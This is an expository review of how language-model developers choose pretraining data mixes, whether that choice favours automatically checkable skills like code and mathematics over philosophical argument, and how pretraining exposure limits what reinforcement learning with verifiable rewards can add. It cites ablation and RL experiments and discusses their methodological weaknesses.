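Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models, mostly with hundreds of millions to a few billion active parameters, and limited data repetition to eight times. Its developers alternated between adjusting the shares of about ten broad categories and the shares of the datasets within each. They then trained larger models on a few promising mixes and kept the best mix. They had learned from an earlier project that results from small models can be misleading, because the ranking of two mixes on a test of scientific text reversed as training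 went on.

Mid-training involves more hand-picking. To test a dataset, the Ai2 developers typically continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from it and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with one trained further on web text alone. They tried 25 sources of mathematics in 80 such runs and kept five. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) compared mathematics datasets by giving each in turn a 30% share of a late-stage mix. Developers use these methods to find the best mathematics data after they have already decided to look for it.

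### What the tests reward

Ai2's main results for its base models list 39 scores:

| Group | Tests | How a computer scores them |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3) | GSM8K, GSM Symbolic, MATH | compares the final answer with a key |
| Code (7) | BigCodeBench, HumanEval, DeepSeek LeetCode, DS-1000, MBPP, and multi-language versions of HumanEval and MBPP | runs the code |
| Multiple choice, science and medicine (5) | ARC, MMLU STEM, MedMCQA, MedQA, SciQ | compares the choice with a key |
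| Multiple choice, other subjects (11) | MMLU humanities, MMLU social sciences, MMLU other, CSQA, PIQA, SocialIQA, CoQA, DROP, Jeopardy, Natural Questions, SQuAD | compares the choice with a key |
| Short answers and completions (9) | HellaSwag, WinoGrande, LAMBADA, Basic Skills, DROP, Jeopardy, Natural Questions, SQuAD, CoQA | compares the answer with a stored one |
| Held back from development (4) | LBPP, BBH, MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Math | runs the code or compares with a key |

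All 39 scores come from tests whose answers can be checked automatically. Several tests appear twice because the developers used them in two formats. The developers used the first 35 scores to choose mid-training data, and easier versions based on bits per byte to choose the pretraining mix. Their wider suite also measures how well a model predicts difficult tokens in chatbot conversations, which have no correct answer.

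MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, includes philosophy and moral disputes in its humanities section. But the questions are multiple choice, so they reward knowing what a philosopher argued or which answer the examiner expects. None of the 39 scores depends on the quality of an argument the model wrote.

Microsoft AI chose its mix without checking any answers. Its developers measured how well each model predicted text that they had kept out of training, such as private code, worked solutions to graduate-level problems and discussions from online forums. They combined the results, scaled against a reference model, into one number:

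target = 0.5 × code + 0.175 × science + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × other languages

As with the loss, lower is better. Code, science and mathematics have 85% of the weight and received about 76% of the pretraining tokens. The developers say they chose these weights because they were focusing on how well the finished model does at code and reasoning.

This method would work just as well with essays on free will as with code, because it only needs text to predict. A developer who wanted a mix for philosophy could collect unpublished essays by good philosophers and give them half the weight. A model might predict these essays well without being able to argue well, but philosophy would at least count in choosing the mix. Microsoft AI's preference for code therefore came from the weights its developers chose, not from the lack of an automatic check for philosophy.

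### What quality filters prefer

Before choosing a mix, developers throw away most of what they collect. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove about 85% of them, including spam, very short pages and non-English pages. Removing duplicates then left 9.7 billion.

They then scored each remaining page with a quality classifier, a small program trained to distinguish good examples from bad ones. The good examples came from collections of instructions with answers, chatbot conversations, and a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web pages. A page scores well if its wording resembles a helpful explanation. The classifier relies on words and short phrases, so it can't measure whether an argument is sound. It would probably score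 a clear summary of Kant's ethics higher than a rambling blog post, but it might also score the summary higher than a difficult and original essay.

The developers used the classifier to rank pages within each topic, then discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the top 5% up to seven times. Classifier scores therefore determined which pages about politics went into the training data, but the mixing method set the total amount of politics. The classifier favoured explanation, and this effect is separate from the mixing method's emphasis on science and software.

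For mathematics and code, Ai2's developers used datasets that others had already filtered for educational value. Microsoft AI also scored web pages for educational value and level. For mid-training, its developers looked for scientific reasoning, mainly in PDFs. They kept documents that were technically correct, showed at least an intermediate depth of reasoning and analysed their subject instead of only stating facts. A good philosophy paper could meet the last two conditions, but people would find it much harder to agree on whether it was correct.

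### Does selection favour checkable tasks?

The evidence supports the objection that developers introduce a preference for checkable tasks into pretraining through their choice of data. Nearly all of Ai2's tests can be scored automatically, and optimising the data for them increased the share of science and software. Microsoft AI directly assigned most of the weight in its data to code, science and mathematics.

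Ettinger and colleagues made a choice during mid-training that shows how this can happen unintentionally. They tried a mix with more mathematics, code and thinking traces, which improved results on mathematics and code but worsened them on question answering, so they settled on a compromise. They could measure the decline because question answering has answer keys. If that mix had also made the model worse at philosophical argument, none of their scores would have shown it.

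However, tests that can be scored automatically need not be about technical subjects. Of the 35 scores that guided Olmo 3's development, 20 cover reading, general knowledge and everyday common sense. A model trained on little besides code would probably do badly on them. These tests protect the breadth of a model's knowledge but not its ability to argue about contested questions.

Developers might also favour code for reasons unrelated to how easily they can check it. Customers pay for coding tools, and developers may hope that training on code improves other kinds of reasoning.

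General web text dominates the pretraining data of some models but not others, so it can't support a general claim that pretraining is neutral. It makes up 76% of the tokens in Olmo 3, slightly less than half in Nemotron 3 Ultra, where it is still the largest category, and 15% in MAI-Base-1. Even if all of Microsoft AI's science and mathematics data had come from web pages and counted as web text, the MAI-Base-1 figure would be 36%, well below the share of code.

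The reply is stronger when it uses absolute amounts. MAI-Base-1 was trained on about 7.3 trillion tokens from outside code, science and mathematics, which is more than Olmo 3's entire pretraining corpus. So a model whose data has a large share of code can still have been trained on plenty of history, politics and philosophy, even though it has had much more practice at code.

But most general web text contains little conceptual or strategic reasoning. The 24 topics that Ai2 used to sort web pages include "Food and Dining" and "Fashion and Beauty", but not philosophy or strategy. Philosophical writing is presumably spread across topics such as religion, politics and literature, so the mixing method could not increase its share separately. None of the three developers gives a figure for philosophy's share. If it were 0.1% of general web text, Olmo 3 and MAI-Base-1 would each have been trained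 on about 4.5 billion tokens of philosophy. Olmo 3 would have been trained on about 34 times as much mathematics, and MAI-Base-1 on about 350 times as much.

### What outsiders don't know

Ettinger and colleagues point out that leading research on RLVR has relied on models whose developers released the parameters but not the pretraining or mid-training data. Even Microsoft AI, which published the share of its training data in each category, keeps the full list of datasets and suppliers private for legal, safety, privacy and competitive reasons.

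Developers of closed models usually describe their data only in general terms, such as public web pages, licensed material and synthetic text, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is code or how much other models wrote. Outsiders also don't know which internal tests guided the mix, or whether a developer has paid experts to write out philosophical or strategic arguments. If a closed model is weak at philosophy, the cause could be a lack of philosophical text, a filter that removed the best of it, or post-training.

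MAI-Base-1 may be the closest public comparison, because a large company built it to compete with commercial models. But Microsoft AI avoided synthetic data, which other developers use heavily, and gave code half the weight in its target. Another company could have chosen very differently on both.

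## Experiments that change the pretraining mix

The make-up of a corpus does not show which skills a model gets from each part of it, so researchers train models that differ only in their data and compare the results. They usually remove one kind of text or vary its share. If they keep the total amount of training the same, other text takes its place, so a model trained without code has also seen more web pages, books and mathematics. Such an experiment measures the effect of exchanging one kind of text for another.

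The experiments so far suggest that pretraining on code and mathematics mostly improves a model's skills in those subjects, with little transfer to others. However, nearly all of these experiments measure skills with tests that have answer keys.

### Leaving out one source at a time

*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta AI chose data for small models of 140 million to 950 million parameters. The team trained one model on all their candidate sources and others that each left out one of seven sources: a collection of code called StarCoder, two collections of mathematics (OpenWebMath and Algebraic Stack), educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu), Wikipedia, scientific preprints, and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They never repeated a document, and they sampled equally from every source so that FineWeb-Edu, with 1.3 trillion tokens, would not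 swamp Wikipedia, with 3.7 billion.

They measured each model's loss on three sets of probe text, covering code, mathematics and general knowledge. The effect of a source on a probe is:

effect = average loss without the source − average loss with all sources

A positive number means that the source helped. The team plotted the results as curves over the course of training, which show the order of importance better than the size of each effect:

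- Removing FineWeb-Edu did the most damage on all three probes, including code and mathematics.
- Removing StarCoder hurt code most, but also hurt mathematics.
- The mathematical sources mainly helped mathematics.
- StarCoder helped mathematics more than OpenWebMath helped code.
- Wikipedia helped with factual knowledge but did little for code or mathematics.

The developers suggest that broad web text helps a model connect different subjects. If so, checkable skills depend partly on text that nobody can check, and cutting general writing to make room for more code could make a model worse at programming.

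The way the team built the probes weakens this conclusion. They took the probe text from the same collections they trained on, so removing StarCoder was bound to raise the loss on a code probe that contains StarCoder samples. The effects across subjects are more informative, because the code and mathematics probes contain no FineWeb-Edu text. But the team chose samples for every probe with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores text for educational value, so the probes may favour the style of writing common in FineWeb-Edu.

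The runs were also short. Each took about 50 GPU-hours, whereas the main pretraining run took about 28,000 GPU-hours for 4 trillion tokens. At the same speed, 50 GPU-hours would cover about 7 billion tokens, or more if the model was smaller.

### Does code teach general reasoning?

Many developers believe that training on code improves reasoning, and early experiments seemed to confirm it. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a 2.6-billion-parameter model did better on most reasoning tasks when its training data included code, even though most of the tasks had nothing to do with programming. It also beat a text-only model five times its size. However, the model with code in its training data saw about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models about 26.5 billion, according to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van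 Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024), so the extra data could explain some of the gain.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, which first appeared in 2024. The study covered 64 Cohere models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In the main comparison, one model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, and another trained on 200 billion tokens of code followed by 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. At 470 million parameters, the second model scored 8.8% higher than the text-only model on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. This gain is relative, so a score of 50 would become 54.4. A model that trained on half code and half text throughout gained only 3.2%.

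Aryabumi and colleagues also made one of the few attempts to measure a fuzzy outcome. They gave models 200 open-ended prompts unrelated to code and had another language model pick the better of two responses. Models trained with code beat the text-only model by 6.6 percentage points (wins minus losses). But the standard error is about 6 or 7 points, depending on the number of ties, so the result could easily be chance. The comparison is also weak evidence on whether code improves philosophical or strategic argument, because the prompts were general requests and a judge may prefer a response because it is clear or complete.

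Petty and colleagues found both gains and losses from training on more code. They trained models with 374 million parameters and repeated each run from five random starting points. In one set of runs, they held the total at 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from 0% to 90%. In the other, they kept all 132 billion tokens of ordinary text and added code, up to the same amount as in the first set.

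Training on code helped models translate sentences into a formal notation. On the harder cases in one such test, the trend in the first set of runs implied a gain of 14.7 percentage points when moving from no code to all code. Code also helped with arithmetic, but when the total amount of training data was fixed, the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code.

Scores fell on general knowledge, on reasoning about fantastical situations and on working out what a speaker implies. In one item on implied meaning, someone asks whether a person is afraid and is told that sharks never attack anybody, which the model has to recognise as a no. These scores fell even when the models had seen just as much ordinary text, so a shortage of it can't be the whole explanation.

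Across all the multiple-choice tasks in the fixed-total runs, code made the effects more varied (p = 0.0002) and increased the largest gains (p = 0.006), but it did not detectably change the average. Code therefore seems to improve some kinds of reasoning at the expense of others. The tasks it harmed are closer to everyday judgement than to mathematics, though they all have answer keys.

### Code or worked reasoning?

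A tutorial on a programming website may state a problem, explain an approach in words, give some code and then check the result. If a model reasons better after training on such pages, the improvement could come from the explanations rather than the code.

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They divided a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven domains. "Code" meant standalone programs, with comments and explanations removed. Mixed pages, such as notebooks and question-and-answer threads, went into a separate domain. They removed either the pure code or the mathematics and filled the gap with more of all the other domains. The mixed pages stayed in throughout, so the experiment tests what programs add to a corpus that already contains explanations of programs.

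Their main models were mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. They also trained conventional models with 1 billion and 5 billion parameters. Each model trained on much less text than the corpus contains. A run of the main model had 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences, which would be about 200 billion tokens if each sequence had 4,096 tokens.

The results for the 5-billion-parameter model show the effect of each source on each skill. The scores are averages over several tests, as percentages:

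| Skill | All data | Without code | Without mathematics | Effect of code | Effect of mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 35.38 | 23.14 | 34.10 | **+12.24** | +1.28 |
| Mathematics | 45.13 | 46.56 | 26.71 | −1.43 | **+18.42** |
| School science questions | 66.64 | 69.93 | 68.89 | −3.29 | −2.25 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 46.64 | 48.51 | 45.76 | −1.87 | +0.88 |
| Everyday common sense | 68.86 | 69.47 | 69.50 | −0.61 | −0.64 |

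Each effect is the score with all data minus the score without the source. For example, the effect for code and programming is 35.38 − 23.14 = 12.24 points. Both sources had a large effect on their own subject. The other effects lie between −3.29 and +1.28 points, and most are negative because the source took the place of other text.

These results are fairly direct evidence that the mix of subjects in a corpus affects the mix of skills a model learns. They also give some reason to doubt that more code or mathematics would make a model better at philosophy, since neither did much for everyday common sense, the category in the table that sounds uncheckable. However, the questions in that category are multiple-choice, about physical situations and likely next events, and have little in common with an argument about ethics.

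Zhao, Fang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that code seriously harms performance on difficult mathematics. In their main model, including code lowered the score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, by 47% in relative terms. But code raised the OlympiadBench score in all four of their other models, from 12.91 to 15.56 in the 5-billion-parameter one. On MATH500, another set of competition problems, code lowered the score in all four, from 45.4 to 38.0 in the largest conventional model.

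Percentages can also exaggerate changes in low scores, and the detailed results give only one score per model, so they don't show how much scores would vary if training were repeated. Some of the figures for the smaller mixture-of-experts models look like copying errors. For example, two models of different sizes have identical average programming scores in all three conditions. The results for the conventional models are therefore safer to rely on, and they suggest that pure code helps little with mathematics on average.

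That still seems to conflict with the MobileLLM-R1 experiments, in which code helped mathematics. One possible reason is that the two teams measured different things. Code could make mathematical text easier to predict, for example by teaching a model notation and nested brackets, without helping it solve more problems. Another possible reason is that Zhao, Fang and colleagues kept the mixed pages, which may already have provided most of the benefit.

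#### Swapping in more structured mathematics

The second experiment in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* kept the amount of mathematical text fixed but changed the kind. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 200,000 samples of code and 200,000 samples of other text, then used it to find mathematical documents laid out somewhat like programs. Such documents tend to divide a problem into explicit steps, cases and checks. The researchers replaced part of their ordinary mathematical text with these documents.

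Average mathematics scores rose by 17.6% in relative terms. The gains were largest on hard tests, at 48% on OlympiadBench and 23% on MATH. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell by 6%, and programming scores fell by only about 1%.

The researchers attribute the gains to visible reasoning, but the documents they selected differed from ordinary mathematical text in other ways. They averaged 4.4 derivation steps, compared with 3.4 in the original MATH samples, but were also more than five times as long and far more heavily indented. A fairer test would compare the selected documents with equally long ones whose steps were missing or out of order.

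In a separate experiment, *It's All Training* (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter model on synthetic questions, reasoning traces and answers, then trained it again on the same questions and answers without the traces, for the same number of tokens. Without the traces, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but its score fell by 9.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and by 10.0 points on a test about nuclear technology. Its recall of facts barely changed, and its score on ConflictQA rose by 3.9 points.

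The usual multiple-choice scores would not have shown this result, so developers who relied on them might have concluded that the reasoning traces were useless. They could just as easily undervalue data relevant to fuzzy skills, such as text containing good philosophical argument.

Results from fine-tuning experiments are somewhat more favourable to code. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared 14 base models without fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on code, ordinary language or an equal mix. Code or the mix did best on 64% of ordinary-language tasks. But two of the four options contained code, so one of them would have come first about half the time by chance, or two-thirds of the time among the three fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that has already learned from a large corpus, so it can't show what code contributed to that corpus.

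### Philosophy, law and debate

No published experiment appears to have varied the amount of philosophical or strategic argument in a pretraining corpus and then measured the quality of a model's arguments. A few have either changed similar text or measured similar skills.

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), researchers removed nine kinds of text, one at a time, from a public corpus called the Pile. These included books, legal text and social text. Each time, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on what remained and tested it on 27 sets of questions. On a scale where the full corpus scores 0, the average results included:

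| Text removed | Share of corpus | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| Legal text | 9% | −0.6 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 |
| Social text | 1% | +0.4 |

Removing books hurt performance more than half as much as removing web pages, although books took up about a quarter of the space. Legal text seems to have contributed little, but the tests used questions with known answers, and a model could learn a great deal about building a legal case without doing any better on them. The researchers also did not replace the text they removed, so removing a larger source left the model with less training data.

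In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) tried to make a finished model, Llama-2-7B, forget 48 kinds of data, one at a time. They reversed the usual training step so that the model became worse at predicting the chosen text, and retrained it on other text whenever its predictions there began to suffer. Forgetting books damaged 16 of the model's measured capabilities more than the average across all the datasets, and forgetting GitHub code did the same to 14.

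This supports the idea that books have broad benefits, but the researchers didn't separate philosophy from novels or manuals. They also acknowledge that existing tests may miss a model's deeper capabilities.

Making a model forget something differs from never teaching it. When the researchers made the model forget Wikipedia's mathematics pages, its loss rose by about 1.6 nats per token on those pages, 0.66 on physics, 0.14 on psychology, 0.11 on history and 0.08 on law. The large effect on physics may reflect a real connection between physics and mathematics. The small effects on the other subjects could come from shared knowledge or from damage done by the forgetting procedure.

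Other researchers have considered argumentative text without testing it. *ALERT* (2022) suggests, based on what the corpus contains, that models can learn to reason about arguments from long Reddit threads. *LogiGAN* (2022), which trained models to reason logically, rejected collections of debates and arguments as too specific to fields such as politics, law and economics, and used a general collection of books instead. The focus on politics and economics would have been an advantage for someone interested in strategic reasoning.

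*Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020) reports the closest positive result. It gave pretrained models further training on synthetic arguments and found improvements in several reasoning skills. But the arguments were simple deductions whose validity a program can check, such as "all whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air". In philosophy, it is often harder to decide whether to accept the premises or whether an objection matters, and nobody can generate reliable examples of that from a logical template.

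The experiments therefore leave open two explanations of weak conceptual reasoning. Models may have been trained on too few good arguments, in which case adding more should help. Or they may have been trained on plenty but lack a signal that distinguishes good arguments from merely plausible ones, in which case more essays would mainly make them better at imitating philosophical writing. The experiments also leave open whether the growing shares of code and mathematics have already made models worse at conceptual reasoning.

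A direct test would need two corpora of the same size. In the first, researchers might replace 5% of ordinary web text with careful philosophical and strategic argument. In the second, they would replace the same 5% with equally careful writing that doesn't argue for anything, such as textbooks and encyclopedia articles. Without the second corpus, they couldn't tell whether any benefit came from the arguments or from better prose. In a run of 100 billion tokens, 5% is 5 billion tokens, which is a large but feasible amount of argument to collect.

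Measuring the outcome would be harder. Experts could rate arguments without knowing which model wrote them, but models small enough for a cheap experiment write arguments too poor to be worth rating. Researchers could instead test whether a model can tell a strong critique from a weak one, using expert ratings like those Cooper and colleagues collected. This would test how well models judge arguments rather than how well they come up with them, but small models might do better than chance.

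### Why small models can mislead

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for the much larger models that people use.

The same change to the pretraining mix can help a smaller model and hurt a larger one. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million parameters on 12 billion tokens and models with 1 billion parameters on 52 billion tokens, using nine mixes of web text, code and reference material. Replacing general web pages with educational ones raised the smaller model's accuracy on natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another) by 5.0 points but lowered the larger model's by 4.4. A developer who tested only the smaller model would have made the wrong choice for the larger one. On science questions, the educational pages helped at both sizes,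 by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

Fan and colleagues also found that a change in the data often affects scores on tests in the same category differently. Among tests of everyday common sense, mixes that improved the score on one test often lowered it on another. If scores on such similar tests can move in opposite directions, a score on everyday common sense is a poor substitute for a measure of strategic reasoning.

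In other cases, the effect keeps its direction but shrinks as models grow. In Zhao, Fang and colleagues' experiments, including code lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score on school science questions by 10.6 points, but the 5-billion-parameter model's by only 3.3. The drop on exam questions shrank from 4.6 points to 1.9. A larger model may have room for several subjects that compete in a small one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the drops kept shrinking, code would lower the largest models' scores very little.

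Small models may also learn something useful that a test can't yet detect. The MobileLLM-R1 paper compared four models that differed only in learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. After pretraining on about 1 trillion tokens, all four scored between 26.9% and 27.9% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gets 25%. After identical mid-training, their scores ranged from 27.6% to 36.3%, so pretraining had left large differences between the models that the exam hadn't detected. A change in the data could also have effects that don't show up at first, and some may appear only after reinforcement learning.

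Measuring loss detects smaller improvements, but it doesn't show what kind they are. Suppose a worked solution has 1,000 tokens. A model trained on one mix learns the usual notation and phrasing, which lowers its loss by 0.01 nats on every token. A model trained on another mix learns to find the key step, which lowers its loss by 2 nats on each of five tokens. Total loss falls by 10 nats in both cases, but only the second improvement is likely to help the model solve the problem. The two kinds of improvement are even harder to tell apart on a philosophical essay, because it has no final answer to check.

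Finally, fixed-budget experiments don't quite match the choices of large developers, who can use more computing power to add code without removing other data. MAI-Base-1's training data, for example, had far more code than Olmo 3's but about as much general web text. Petty and colleagues tested adding code this way and still found losses on some tasks, but their largest run used 264 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of MAI-Base-1's total.

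## How pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can add

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can reward only outputs that a model sometimes produces, and before RLVR starts, those outputs depend on the model's pretraining data. If RLVR doubles a model's score in mathematics, it may have worked only because the pretraining corpus contained so much mathematics. The same training might do nothing for a subject missing from the corpus.

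Several teams have tested this by pretraining models on known data, varying its amount or kind, and then applying reinforcement learning to each model.

### When rewards are too rare to learn from

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and makes n attempts. Then:

chance of any reward = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 64 attempts, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of any reward in 64 attempts | Average number of attempts per success |
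|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 6.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.064% | 100,000 |

If each of the last two models tried the problem ten times, all the attempts would probably fail, even though one model would receive 100 times as many rewards as the other during reinforcement learning.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

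advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9 and each failure's is about −0.13. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls such problems "zero-hit", and *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) shows that, in a simplified form of GRPO, they contribute nothing to the model's update. A problem the model always solves also contributes nothing.

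Changing the algorithm may not help a model learn a task it never solves. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a graph-search task that their base model never solved. They tried methods that reward partial progress, encourage varied attempts or assign credit more precisely, but the model didn't start learning with any of them. When they added easier problems to the training set, the model learned from those first and eventually solved the original task, with no change to the algorithm. A tiny success rate is therefore less of an obstacle when developers have easier problems that lead up to the hard one.

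A few chance successes may not be enough for a model to learn a new action. In the simulated world of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model reliably learned a new action only if it could be expected to succeed with it in more than about 35 groups of attempts. Well below that number, the model's behaviour didn't change, and near it, the outcome depended on luck. With 64 attempts per group and a success rate of 0.00001, reaching 35 such groups would take about 3.5 million attempts. The figure of 35 applies only to that world and training recipe.

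Making more attempts at each problem is not always the best use of computing power. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared 5 and 64 attempts per problem on school-level word problems. Final scores were similar, but 5 attempts needed less computing power. The formula suggests why. With a success rate of 0.1 and 640 attempts to spend, a developer could try 10 problems 64 times each and get a reward on nearly all 10, or try 128 problems 5 times each and get a reward on about 52. When successes are very rare, how the attempts are divided makes little difference, and only a higher success rate or many more attempts will help.

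### How much exposure is enough

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured how much exposure a model needs before reinforcement learning helps. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. A program generated each problem as a set of quantities that depend on one another, then turned it into a story, such as one about animals in zoos. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, so a lucky guess at the answer did not count.

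In one experiment, the pretraining data contained problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting and a varying share of two-operation problems in a second setting. The team then trained each model with GRPO on 200,000 problems with up to 20 operations, split evenly between the two settings.

When the pretraining data included no examples from the second setting, or only 0.1%, models still could not solve problems in that setting after reinforcement learning. When the share was 1% or more, reinforcement learning produced models that could solve even problems with 20 operations, and the share of problems solved within 128 attempts (pass@128) rose by up to 60 percentage points.

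Every run used the same rewards and reinforcement learning problems, but the rewards worked only on models that had seen enough of the pretraining examples. Those examples never went beyond two operations, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the improvement. Someone who saw only the 0.1% run might wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning is useless, or give it nearly all the credit after seeing only the 1% run.

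The threshold could be anywhere between 0.1% and 1%, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model needs a certain share of relevant text or a certain amount. The second setting required the same arithmetic as the first, so the model only had to connect new words to operations it had already practised. A subject with its own methods of reasoning might require much more relevant text.

Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of which were mathematics, and saved copies along the way. Reinforcement learning on the copy saved after 4 billion tokens raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from about 2% to 18%. For the copy saved after 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did as well as fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

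If the subjects were evenly mixed, the model had already seen about 800 million tokens of mathematics by the 4-billion-token mark, so it was not learning the subject from scratch. The early results were also unreliable. In a blog post on the first version of the work, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the team explains that they ran the earliest copies from four random starting points and reported the best run. Some of the other runs didn't improve at all, even though their training rewards looked almost the same.

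On MATH, the harder set of competition problems, reinforcement learning helped but never matched methods that used worked solutions. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. They pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text as the original 1-billion-parameter model, and they pretrained another 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics. The larger model scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from it than the original did. The model trained on extra mathematics gained much more, although pretraining it took less than a third of the computing power used for the larger model.

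### Whether the head start lasts

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether more reinforcement learning could make up for weak pretraining once a model earns rewards regularly. They used chess, where they could control all the data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, then fine-tuned them on reasoning traces written as sequences of possible moves. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. They ran this step on four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, after different amounts of pretraining.

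They summarised each run with a straight line:

score = reference score + slope × log₁₀(computing power spent on RL / reference amount)

The slope is the number of points gained for every tenfold increase in the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. Pretraining affected both parts of the formula:

- **Reference score:** Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest reference amount and 0.99 at the largest, which was 10,000 times greater.
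- **Slope:** Models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. The correlation between the slope and the logarithm of the token count was 0.84.

Better-pretrained models therefore started ahead and tended to extend their lead, at least on puzzles hard enough to leave room for improvement. Reinforcement learning still mattered a great deal. As total computing power grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the smallest of the four models.

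Shen and colleagues then checked the pattern on text. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of which came from mathematical web pages, and saved 14 copies between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. After the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the copies with more pretraining again scored higher on mathematics problems and improved faster. All the copies came from one run, so their loss fell as their token count rose, and this check can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of more tokens. In both experiments, the pretraining data matched the subject of the rewards. A model's average loss on a general corpus might be a much worse guide to how it responds to rewards in one subject.

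*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) suggests that good rewards can't easily replace missing knowledge. It applied reinforcement learning to ordinary language models playing chess, with graded rewards for the quality of each move as well as for finding the best one. It reports that the models levelled off far below expert play, and traces this to the pretrained models' poor understanding of chess. Chess is a strategic task with an excellent automatic check, so a lack of checkability can't explain the result.

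AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, is an exception because it became stronger than any human chess player without studying human games. But it played against copies of itself, so it could win games and learn from them even when it played badly. It also chose from a short list of legal moves, whereas a language model with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof.

#### Adding reasoning data early

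Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether a head start from better data lasts in larger language models. They pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline used only a general corpus, which already contained some mathematics and code. For the other three, the team replaced 20% of the tokens with questions and worked answers:

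- a large, varied collection, of which 56% was mathematics, 17% code and 27% science and general reasoning
- a small, carefully chosen collection with long chains of reasoning
- both collections together

They then fine-tuned all four on the same high-quality examples. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so the two columns of average scores can't be compared with each other:

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
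|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 26.6 |
| Small collection | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Adding the small collection to the large one seemed to make no difference after pretraining, but it raised scores by about 4 points after fine-tuning. A developer who judged data only by its effect on the base model would have discarded the small collection. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* gives a mathematical account of how varied pretraining data could produce abilities that become visible only in later stages of training.

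Doubling the fine-tuning data raised the baseline to 34.0, still below the weakest of the other three. However, those three had also seen about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining. The comparison shows that adding this data early helped, but not that the same total amount would have helped less if the team had saved it all for later.

Finally, the team applied reinforcement learning to the baseline and to the model trained on both collections. The baseline then averaged 37.9 on eight tests, and the other model averaged 56.7. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, they scored 12.3 and 45.2 respectively.

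Akter and colleagues conclude that the early advantage widens at every stage, but they used different tests at each stage. Four of the tests appear both after pretraining and after reinforcement learning, and they give a mixed answer:

| Tests | Stage | No reasoning data | Both collections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH-500 | After pretraining | 47.2 | 72.4 | 25.2 |
| GSM8K and MATH-500 | After reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 90.1 | 12.2 |
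| MMLU and MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | After pretraining | 47.1 | 54.5 | 7.4 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | After reinforcement learning | 38.9 | 64.9 | 26.0 |

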